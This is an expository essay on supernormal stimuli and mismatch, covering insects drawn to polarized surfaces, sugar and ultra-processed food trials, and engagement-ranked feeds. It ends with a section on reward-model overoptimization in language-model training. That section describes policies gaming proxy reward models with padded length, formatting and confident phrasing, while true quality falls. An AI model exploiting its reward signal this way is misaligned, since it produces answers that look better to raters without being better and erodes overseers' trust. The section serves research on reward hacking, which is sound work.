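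*Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) brought many examples into one framework. National Geographic (2013) illustrated its report on the review with a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light. Attacking small glowing things presumably served the frog well when those things were insects. ideonexus' *Bird Feeders, Pornography, and Other Evolutionary Traps* reproduces the review's photographs of an albatross that died from swallowing colourful floating rubbish and of mayflies covering a shop window, where they are mating and laying eggs.

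These examples look alike, but each needs its own evidence. Robertson, in *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence*, warns that much of the literature cited for ecological traps may be weak because few researchers had a clear account of what a trap is. An animal in a poor habitat may have settled there only because its competitors had filled the better ones. To demonstrate a trap, a researcher has to show that animals prefer the habitat when they have a choice and that they do worse there than in other available habitats.

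Robertson and Richard Hutto published the full framework in 2006, describing three ways a trap can form. The cue may become more attractive while the habitat stays the same. The habitat may become worse while the cue stays the same, as when grassland birds nest in a hayfield that is mown before the chicks can fly. Or both changes may happen together. The hayfield, like the songbird's missed caterpillars, is a case of mismatch without a supernormal stimulus.

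The best evidence for a trap of the combined kind comes from insects that breed in water. Light reflected from calm water vibrates mostly in the horizontal plane, and mayflies, dragonflies and many flies use this polarization to find water. *Method to improve the survival of night-swarming mayflies near bridges* lists asphalt roads, solar panels, glass buildings, black plastic sheeting and gravestones among the artificial surfaces that also reflect strongly polarized light. In 2010, Gábor Horváth and colleagues found that solar panels polarized reflected light almost completely at the most favourable angle, compared with 30 to 70 per cent for water. In field tests, several groups of insects made egg-laying movements above the panels more often than above surfaces that polarized less, including water.

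Eggs laid on a dry road or a solar panel die, and the adults may also dry out because they cannot leave the signal, as *Horsefly reactions to black surfaces* notes. As with the intensity dimensions in the previous section, the response seems to keep rising as the degree of polarization exceeds the natural range. Removing the cue removes most of the attraction. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports that horseflies and mayflies almost ignored solar panels whose covers copied the surface texture of rose petals.

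Other features of the surroundings can strengthen a trap. *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context* (Robertson, Campbell and colleagues, 2017) examines lamps near asphalt. Many night-flying insects steer by the moon, and an artificial light imitates it. A road also polarizes the light it reflects, so it looks like a pond to the insects.

An animal might learn to escape a trap, as gull chicks learn to prefer real heads to cardboard ones. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* explains that the first encounter is dangerous because animals respond to a novel object in whatever way used to suit its cues, so they attack if they smell food and flee if they smell danger. A mayfly gets no second encounter, because it lives as an adult for a few hours or days and lays its eggs once. Natural selection could still change the response, but only over many generations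 and only if some mayflies already respond differently.

### What sweetness signalled

People can adjust over lifetimes and generations, and they know a great deal about what they eat. Sugar is the human case with the longest record. A liking for sweetness once led people to the energy in ripe fruit and honey. In 1973 Desor, Maller and Turner found that newborns drink more of a sweet solution than of plain water, and more still if it is sweeter, which suggests that the liking does not depend on having learned what sugar does.

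But taste is only part of the evaluator. After an animal swallows, sensors in its gut detect sugar and fat and signal the brain, which then revises how much it values the taste that came before. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues tested mice with a genetic defect that prevents them from tasting sweetness. With experience, these mice came to prefer sugar water to plain water, but they did not come to prefer water with the calorie-free sweetener sucralose. Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues (2020) gave normal mice a choice between sugar and an artificial sweetener. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they switched almost entirely to sugar.

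This arrangement should correct a misleading taste, because a food that tastes sweet but provides no energy loses value with experience. But it depends on taste and energy arriving in roughly familiar proportions. Maria Veldhuizen, Dana Small and colleagues (2017) gave 15 adults five equally sweet drinks, each with its own flavour and between 0 and 150 kilocalories from a nearly tasteless carbohydrate. After several days, the brain responded most strongly to the flavour alone of the 75-kilocalorie drink, whose energy matched its sweetness, rather than that of the 150-kilocalorie drink. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the brain learns less well when sweetness and energy don't match.

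Modern food manufacturing separates taste from nutrition. Refining removes the water, fibre and bulk of the plant, so a few mouthfuls contain as much sugar as several pieces of fruit. Sweeteners supply the taste without the energy. Manufacturers can also combine fat with sugar or starch, a mixture that people like very much and that rarely occurs in natural foods, although milk is an exception. In a 2018 study by Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues, hungry adults bid more for snacks that contained both fat and carbohydrate than for equally caloric and equally liked snacks rich in only one of them.

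Plants produced sweetness without the matching calories long before food companies did. Some West African fruits contain brazzein, a protein that tastes intensely sweet to people and monkeys and takes the plant much less energy to make than sugar. Elaine Guevara and colleagues reported in 2016 that gorillas have mutations in a sweet-taste receptor gene at sites that matter for detecting brazzein, and proposed that these mutations evolved because they keep gorillas from being deceived. If so, selection against responding to misleadingly strong sweetness can correct the preference, as Staddon's argument about one-sided selection implies.

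Sweeteners also help test whether a detached cue must do harm. In a 2022 review for the World Health Organization, Rios-Leyvraz and Montez pooled randomized trials and found that people who used sweeteners weighed 0.71 kg less, on average, than those who did not. Long-term observational studies associate sweeteners with higher weight, but people who are gaining weight may be more likely to choose them. In the short term, at least, a sweet taste seems less harmful without calories than with a lot of them.

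### How sugar became a staple

The anthropologist Sidney Mintz recounted the history of sugar in Britain in *Sweetness and Power* (1985). The English consumed about 4 pounds of sugar per person per year in the first decade of the eighteenth century and 18 pounds a century later. By 1900 sugar supplied nearly one-fifth of the calories in the English diet. Human taste receptors cannot have changed much in two hundred years, so the cause lies in the supply. Enslaved people on Caribbean plantations produced the sugar, and labourers could afford it once prices fell, which the repeal of import duties helped bring about in the nineteenth century.

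Mintz did not think a love of sweetness alone explained how much sugar the British ate. The French had the same taste for sweetness but ate much less sugar. British factory workers had little time or fuel for cooking, and tea with sugar and bread with jam gave them quick, hot and cheap calories. In his account, planters, merchants and the state had an interest in selling more. The inherited preference made the trade possible, and economic and political arrangements determined how much it grew.

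Cheap sugar may have benefited people who were short of calories. The end of wartime rationing later provided something close to an experiment on whether sugar does harm. Britain stopped rationing sugar in September 1953, and average consumption soon roughly doubled, from about 40 to 80 grams a day. Tadeja Gracner, Claire Boone and Paul Gertler (2024) compared adults conceived or born shortly before and shortly after that date. Those who had spent their earliest life under rationing had about a 35 per cent lower risk of type 2 diabetes and a 20 per cent lower risk of high blood pressure in later life. Sugar may not account for the whole difference, because rationing of other foods ended in the same period, though consumption of those foods changed much less. The study also covers only exposure in the womb and in infancy, so it does not show how starting to eat more sugar in middle age affects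 health.

### What happens when researchers control the food

Feeding trials, in which researchers supply everything the participants eat, give more direct evidence about adults. Most recent ones have tested ultra-processed food. In their NOVA classification, the Brazilian epidemiologist Carlos Monteiro and his colleagues use this term for industrial formulations made mostly from food extracts and additives. The category includes sweets and soft drinks, but also breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, so these trials test more than sugary products.

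In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) housed 20 adults in a US National Institutes of Health ward for four weeks. Each person received ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. Meals on both diets provided about twice as much food as each person needed and contained the same amounts of energy, sugar, fat, fibre and sodium. Participants ate as much as they wanted, and they ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on that diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one.

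Exaggerated sweetness or flavour does not seem to explain this. Participants ate about as much sugar on one diet as on the other (93 and 97 grams a day), and they did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. They ate those meals faster, by 17 kilocalories a minute, and the solid food in them held about 85 per cent more energy per gram. The two diets matched in overall energy density only because the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in drinks, which do little to make people feel full. Hall and colleagues suggest that people can chew and swallow soft food before the body signals fullness. The ultra-processed diet also contained slightly less protein, and the researchers calculated that a drive to eat enough of it could explain at most half of the difference in energy intake.

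The difference varied during the trial. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kilocalories each day, though participants still ate 459 more in its second week than in the second week of the unprocessed diet. On the one day a week they spent in a sealed chamber to have their energy use measured, they ate almost the same amount on both diets. The trial is strong evidence that this ultra-processed menu led to overeating for two weeks, but only weak evidence that taste overrides judgement.

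Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, tested healthier ultra-processed food over a longer period. They delivered food to 55 adults in England, nearly all women and all overweight or obese, for eight weeks on each diet. Both diets followed the British government's dietary guidelines. Participants lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one, a difference of about one percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 1.87). Their usual diet was already two-thirds ultra-processed, so the healthier ultra-processed diet was an improvement for them.

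Their behaviour also shows the appeal of the ultra-processed food. Of the 12 people who withdrew, 10 did so during the minimally processed diet and none during the other. Participants rated the flavours of the minimally processed meals lower, yet they reported better control over their cravings on that diet. Triglycerides improved more on the minimally processed diet, but LDL cholesterol improved more on the ultra-processed one. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a 2026 review, reverses the trial's LDL result, reporting the greater improvement on the minimally processed diet.

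Researchers later ran several trials to identify which property of the food matters. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 Dutch adults two diets that were both about 95 per cent ultra-processed. One used foods whose texture slows eating, and the other used foods that people eat quickly. The researchers matched the diets for portion size, energy density and how much people liked them. Participants ate 369 fewer kilocalories a day on the slow diet, and the difference lasted the full two weeks. The slow diet also offered less fat, so the diets differed in more than texture. Body weight did not differ between the diets, although body fat fell slightly on the slow one.

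A follow-up at the National Institutes of Health varied energy density and the share of "hyperpalatable" foods. Hall (2024), in slides for a talk, described four one-week diets, three of them ultra-processed. According to This Is Tucson, he told a conference that the first 18 participants ate about 1,000 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet high in both properties than on minimally processed food. He said they ate less on ultra-processed diets with different levels of these properties. These results were preliminary. BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* lists a final enrolment of 66 and a completion date of August 2025.

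The word "hyperpalatable" is misleading here because a food can be classified that way without anybody preferring it. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* distinguishes two ways to measure palatability, which are asking people how much they like a food and classifying the food by its proportions of fat, sugar and salt. The follow-up trial used the second kind of definition, under which 53 per cent of the energy in even the minimally processed diet came from hyperpalatable foods. A link between such foods and overeating therefore does not by itself show that exaggerated pleasure is the cause.

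Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, looked at what Hall's original participants chose from their plates. They gave each item a "blend index", 1 − |2x − 1|, where x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from carbohydrate and fat. An item with equal energy from both scores 1, one with three times as much from carbohydrate as from fat scores 0.5, and one with no fat scores 0. Ultra-processed items eaten at lunch averaged 0.65 and unprocessed ones 0.43. On both diets, people combined items into meals that were more evenly blended than the items themselves, and they ate more calories when a meal was close to an even blend. Ultra-processed food made such a blend easy to reach because manufacturers had already mixed carbohydrate with fat.

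On the unprocessed diet the same people ate 57 per cent more food by weight, much of it fruit and vegetables, but took in fewer calories. Brunstrom and colleagues propose that people seek vitamins and minerals as well as energy, and that unprocessed foods rich in one are often not rich in the other, so fruit and vegetables displace higher-calorie food. If they are right, the evolved evaluator works reasonably well on the kinds of food it evolved with. But this is a reanalysis of 20 people's meals, and people who like fruit and get full on it would produce much the same data without seeking vitamins.

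Not every trial has found overeating. In *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025), 27 people aged 18 to 25 ate a fixed amount of energy for two weeks, with either 81 per cent or none of it from ultra-processed food, and then ate freely from a buffet. The earlier diet made no difference to how much they ate at the buffet. Those aged 18 to 21 did eat more after the ultra-processed diet, but this came from an exploratory analysis of a small subgroup. Unlike Hall's trial, the experiment tested whether such a diet changes later appetite.

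### Milkshakes and dopamine

One popular explanation is that food high in fat and sugar affects the brain as addictive drugs do, by releasing abnormally large amounts of dopamine in the striatum, a region involved in reward. Darcey, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (2024; published in *Cell Metabolism* in 2025), using the brain-scanning method that researchers use for drugs. They injected participants with a radioactive tracer that binds to dopamine receptors. When the brain releases dopamine, less of the tracer binds because dopamine occupies some of the receptors. The researchers scanned 50 young adults after an overnight fast and again starting 30 minutes after they began drinking a 418-kilocalorie vanilla milkshake.

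Average binding in the striatum was 2.9 both before and after the milkshake. Responses varied widely between people, but the variation was not significantly related to body fat. Stimulant drugs lower binding by about 10 to 20 per cent, so the result counts against a response that large. The scans could miss a smaller response, because two scans of the same person under the same conditions can differ by about 6 per cent. Nicotine, which is addictive, lowers binding by only about 5 per cent. The result therefore leaves open whether milkshakes can be addictive in some other way. Avena, Gold and Gearhardt (2025) replied in *Missed signals* that the scans may fail to capture the addictive potential of such food.

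An earlier pilot study by Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, did find a dopamine response. Darcey and colleagues suspect that positive results in much smaller samples were chance findings. In exploratory analyses of their own data, people whose dopamine response was in the expected direction found the milkshake more pleasant than others did, and stronger responses in parts of the striatum were correlated with eating more cookies at a later buffet. These correlations were weak, and the researchers tested many.

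### Feeds ranked by engagement

Unlike a cookie recipe, a social media feed can differ for every user and change from one hour to the next. Twitter made this process unusually visible in March 2023 by publishing much of its recommendation code. For each post a user might see, a neural network predicted the probability of several reactions. The system multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and ranked the posts by the sum. In April 2023 a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then responded to had a weight of 75, and a report for abuse −369.

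Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking one post and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it. Its score is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.077. Another post has only a 2 per cent chance of a like but a 1 per cent chance of a reply, and scores 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.145. The feed ranks the second post higher because it is more likely to start an argument, even though the user is five times as likely to like the first. According to Twitter's documentation, engineers first chose the weights so that each kind of reaction contributed about equally to the score on average, and later adjusted them from time to time to improve the platform's metrics.

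Such adjustments usually rely on experiments in which the company shows different groups of users two versions of the ranking and keeps the one with the better numbers. In 2017 Facebook began weighting emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as heavily as likes. Merrill and Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* in 2021 that Facebook's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Its staff did not need to know which human responses the ranking exploited, because the experiments favored whatever kept people reacting.

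In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared such a ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 Twitter users and collected the first posts in each person's personalized feed, along with the posts that person would have seen if Twitter had shown the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Participants rated both sets and said, for each post, whether they wanted to see others like it.

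Of the political posts that the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological set. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's selection. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political ones. Ranking posts by stated preference instead reduced anger and hostility, though it also tended to favour the reader's own side. In this audit of one platform in one month, engagement matched readers' preferences on average but not for emotionally charged political posts.

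In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow tested how deactivating Facebook affects people's lives. They recruited 2,743 users before the 2018 US elections and asked how much money each would want to deactivate their account for four weeks. They then paid a random group of those who asked for less than $102 to do it. This group gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. Compared with the control group, they knew less about the news, held less polarized views on policy, and reported well-being that was 0.09 standard deviations higher. Allcott and his co-authors estimated that this gain in well-being was 25 to 40 per cent of the effect of psychological treatments such as individual therapy. Several weeks after the experiment, the paid group still used Facebook about a fifth less than the control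 group.

Allcott and colleagues (2025) found smaller benefits in a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. People who deactivated Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, relative to people who deactivated it for one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations.

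Closing an account removes friends, news and event invitations along with the ranking, so these results cannot show what the ranking does. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) tested the ranking separately during the same election campaign by giving a random set of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, so the ranking clearly had appeal, but their political attitudes and polarization did not change significantly. Together, the experiments show that feeds have an easily detected effect on time spent and do small but real harm to mood on average.

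### Is most of modern life supernormal?

The Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett made the broadest claim about such cases in *Supernormal Stimuli: How Primal Urges Overran Their Evolutionary Purpose* (2010). She argues that people make supernormal stimuli for themselves, as Tinbergen made them for birds. Her examples include junk food, which exaggerates the cues of nourishing food, and pornography, which exaggerates those of a willing mate. Dolls and toy animals have larger eyes and rounder faces than real infants. Television gives someone sitting alone the faces and laughter of companions, and war propaganda exaggerates the threat from strangers. Barrett adds that people, unlike birds, can recognize a cue as artificial and decide not to respond.

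The strength of the evidence varies across these cases. Experiments can show that toys with exaggerated infant features attract people, but few people think teddy bears harm children. Much of the evidence on pornography and television is correlational, so it may reflect lonely or unhappy people using more of both. Randomized trials on food and social media have found harm, but the people who overate in Hall's trial did not find the food more pleasant. For war or television, it is hard even to say what the natural cue would be.

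Critics also object that mismatch explanations require knowledge of the ancestral environments in which a trait was adaptive, and people lived in forests, deserts and Arctic coasts under very different conditions. The biologist Marlene Zuk argues in *Paleofantasy* (2013) that there was no single period to which human bodies were perfectly suited, and that some traits have changed quickly. The ability to digest milk in adulthood, for instance, spread within the last 10,000 years in populations that kept cattle. Frank Marlowe and colleagues estimated that the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania, get about 15 per cent of their calories from honey. That is not far below the share that sugar supplied to the English in 1900, yet obesity and diabetes are rare among the Hadza. Concentrated sweetness may therefore be less novel than proponents of the mismatch account assume, and other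 changes, such as a steady supply that takes no effort to obtain, may matter more.

A defender can reply that a mismatch hypothesis needs only evidence that a particular cue predicted something in the past and no longer does, not a complete picture of the past. The evidence is good for polarized light as a cue to water, because ponds still exist and biologists can measure them. It is much weaker for tastes in faces or stories.

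Another difficulty is that among people who live in the same town and use the same shops, some become obese and others stay lean for life. Jane Wardle and colleagues (2008) studied more than 5,000 pairs of British twins born in the mid-1990s, well after cheap, energy-dense food had become common, and attributed 77 per cent of the variation in the children's body mass index to genetic differences. This is compatible with mismatch, since a changed environment could raise everyone's risk while genes determine who is most affected. But it casts doubt on the idea of a single human response to sugar, and it makes the average effect in a trial a poor guide to the effect on any one person.

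An economist might object instead that people who eat candy or scroll through a feed are getting what they want, since health and time are only two of the things they care about. People may also choose ultra-processed food to save money. In Hall's trial, the ingredients for 2,000 kilocalories a day of ultra-processed meals cost $106 a week, against $151 for unprocessed meals. Observing what people choose is not enough to determine whether a product serves their interests.

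Experiments are more informative when people can make decisions about their own future behaviour. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some participants to use their phones less and offered others a tool to limit their own screen time. The paid participants continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped. Many of those with the tool set binding limits on themselves, which they would have had no reason to do if they were fully content with their choices. The economists estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31 per cent of social media use, which implies that most of the use was what people wanted.

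Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found a further reason why use can overstate value. American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave together. Part of what kept them on the platform was not wanting to be the only one absent, a social pressure that has no parallel in a beetle's attraction to a bottle.

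## How quality rises and then falls as a reward model is optimized

Most of the trials of food and social media compared two or three versions of a product. Such trials can show that one version does more harm than another, but not how benefit turns into harm as a cue grows stronger. With a language model, researchers can measure how quality changes throughout optimization, because they decide how hard to optimize and can score as many answers as they like. In most experiments, quality rises to a peak and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

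### Measuring the curve with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues published the first detailed measurements of this kind in 2022. They replaced human raters with a gold reward model because neighbouring points on the curve differ only slightly in quality, so each one needs many judgements.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO. In separate experiments they varied the proxy's size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, the number of comparisons used to train it, the policy's size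 and the strength of the KL penalty. They expressed gold reward in standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

Two formulas summarize the results. Both use the distance d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its training data, and they differ between the two methods. Roughly, α determines how quickly quality improves at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall.

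For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gain is d − 0.2d². It reaches its maximum of α²/(4β) = 1.25 at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. That distance corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt.

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
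| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

Ten samples give 72 per cent of the maximum gain, and a hundred give 94 per cent. After the peak, the gain falls slowly as more samples are drawn. It returns to zero at d = 5, which would require 200 billion answers to each prompt, more than anyone could draw. With these coefficients, a developer who overdid best-of-n would therefore mostly waste computing time.

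Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = 2.72 (7.4 nats) with a gain of 1.36, and returns to zero at d = 7.39 (about 55 nats). Plotted against d, this curve falls more gradually than it rises, whereas the best-of-n curve is symmetric around its peak.

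Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted, so the formulas describe the curves without explaining them. The reinforcement learning formula is probably wrong very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it accurately predicted the new gold scores when they later drew up to 60,000 samples. The proxy's own score grew roughly in proportion to d, but no simple formula predicted it well at large distances.

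The curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores of single answers are far more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among ten samples was "A sponge". Among a hundred samples, it was a sentence about a tornado stirring up winds full of debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

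### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimization before quality fell. In both methods, β shrank smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters grew. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same, so size hardly affected the initial improvement and mainly delayed the reversal. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mostly to answers outside the reward model's training data, and interpret the smaller β as a sign that larger models are more robust to such answers.

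More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating old ones. A model that guesses at random has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and training four times on the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Weak evidence also suggests that two reward models with the same loss on test data are equally robust to optimization, even if they differ in size and amount of training data.

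Policy size made less difference than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, so it had less to gain. But its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical. In this setting, a more capable policy did not exploit the reward model's errors any faster. The comparison covered only two sizes, both small by current standards, and the researchers warn that their laws may break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

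At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward. The penalty made a run settle at a smaller divergence, which has the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift, even without a KL penalty.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The methods look more alike when we plot gold reward against proxy score. Reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n at first, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold reward.

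The formula also implies a benefit from collecting fresh comparisons during training. If developers divide a run of total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the predicted gain increases by βd ln k. In the reinforcement-learning example above, four stages would add 1.88 to a peak of 1.36. Gao and colleagues did not test this. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and it must fail once the stages become very short.

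### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one, estimating that the best achievable gain grows as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

The argument treats optimization as picking the best item from a large collection. Each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. How good a response the policy can pick is limited by how far it can move from its starting point and by the data. A policy within K nats of the starting one can concentrate on roughly the best response out of e^K. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer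 knows nothing about responses outside the comparisons, so picking one of them yields an average reward.

The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution grows like σ√(2 ln N). Applying this to both limits gives the upper bound that Aouad and colleagues prove:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

They also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of this bound. The bound holds for perfectly consistent raters and for noisy ones whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

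The budget should therefore be about ln(pM). With a smaller budget, the developer misses part of the possible gain. With a larger one, there is not enough data to identify which of the additional responses are good, so further optimization can only exploit the reward model's mistakes. The budget grows with the logarithm of M, so ten times as much data adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, whatever the starting amount. In best-of-n, that allows roughly ten times as many samples.

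Suppose p, the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, is 1 per cent. Then 30,000 comparisons support a budget of ln 300, or 5.7 nats, and 300,000 support ln 3,000, or 8.0 nats. The achievable gain increases with the square root of the budget, so ten times the data improves it by only 18 per cent. Nobody knows the true value of p, which is a simplified measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. The rule therefore indicates how the budget should grow with the data, but the developer has to find a starting value by experiment.

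To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prompts came from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. A fixed policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers paired the responses into comparisons and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached.

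For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) fit peak gain with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Across all proxy sizes, the R² of the √(ln M) curve ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. The lowest values came from noisy labels, which were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula and differed from the noiseless labels about a third of the time. The results hardly changed when an idealized version of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n.

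This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on ln M without the square root fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root gave a clearly better fit only for the larger proxies. The number of prompts also grew with the amount of data, from 2 to 1,000, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied prompts. The experiment tested the height of the peak, while the advice on how large a budget to set comes from the theory. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, but the gold scores were skewed for the four prompts that the researchers examined.

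### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy itself to make the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The change in an answer's log-probability then serves as its reward. Since there is no separate network to exploit, one might expect overoptimization to disappear.

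Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven strengths of the term that keeps the policy near its starting point. They approximated true quality by the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the data set.

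Under all three methods, this share rose with KL divergence, peaked and then fell. Many runs gave their best summaries after only a quarter of the training data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as Gao's formula. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, and the largest held up best, especially with IPO. Policy size hardly mattered in Gao's experiments, but in DPO the policy also acts as the reward model, so the advantage of larger models here may be the same one that Gao and colleagues saw from larger reward models.

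Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons. A rater chose A over B in one and B over A in the other. DPO minimizes its training loss by making A and B equally likely. The loss is the same whether A and B each have a probability of 50 per cent or each have 1 per cent and C has 98 per cent, because neither comparison includes C. Real data sets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many different policies fit them equally well, and some of those policies favour answers that no rater ever saw. In simulations, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability towards such answers. The decline in quality was hard to detect from standard training measures. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model predicted raters' choices had almost no correlation with the quality of its summaries.

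### Length, formatting and confidence

A rater can easily see how long an answer is but may need a long time to check its accuracy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies writing style, and length above all, as the feature that policies most often exploit, padding their answers with repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. Gao and colleagues had already observed optimized policies writing very long answers when short ones would have been better.

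Length is also a simple feature, so a model with limited capacity may be more likely to rely on it. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length accounts for its implicit reward under DPO. The relationship was much stronger in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and it was stronger when the policy had to stay close to its starting point. Correcting for length during training changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, so length cannot have been the only feature involved.

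*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other surface features that can raise a score, including the number of paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". Very little data can create such a bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added misleading pairs to a clean data set. In 0.7 per cent of the training pairs, an answer in bold was labelled better than the identical answer without formatting, and in another 1.4 per cent, a version laid out as a list was labelled better. A standard reward model trained on this data then scored bold answers higher 89.0 per cent of the time and lists higher 92.5 per cent of the time. Filtering out the suspect pairs reduced the bias but made the reward model noticeably worse overall.

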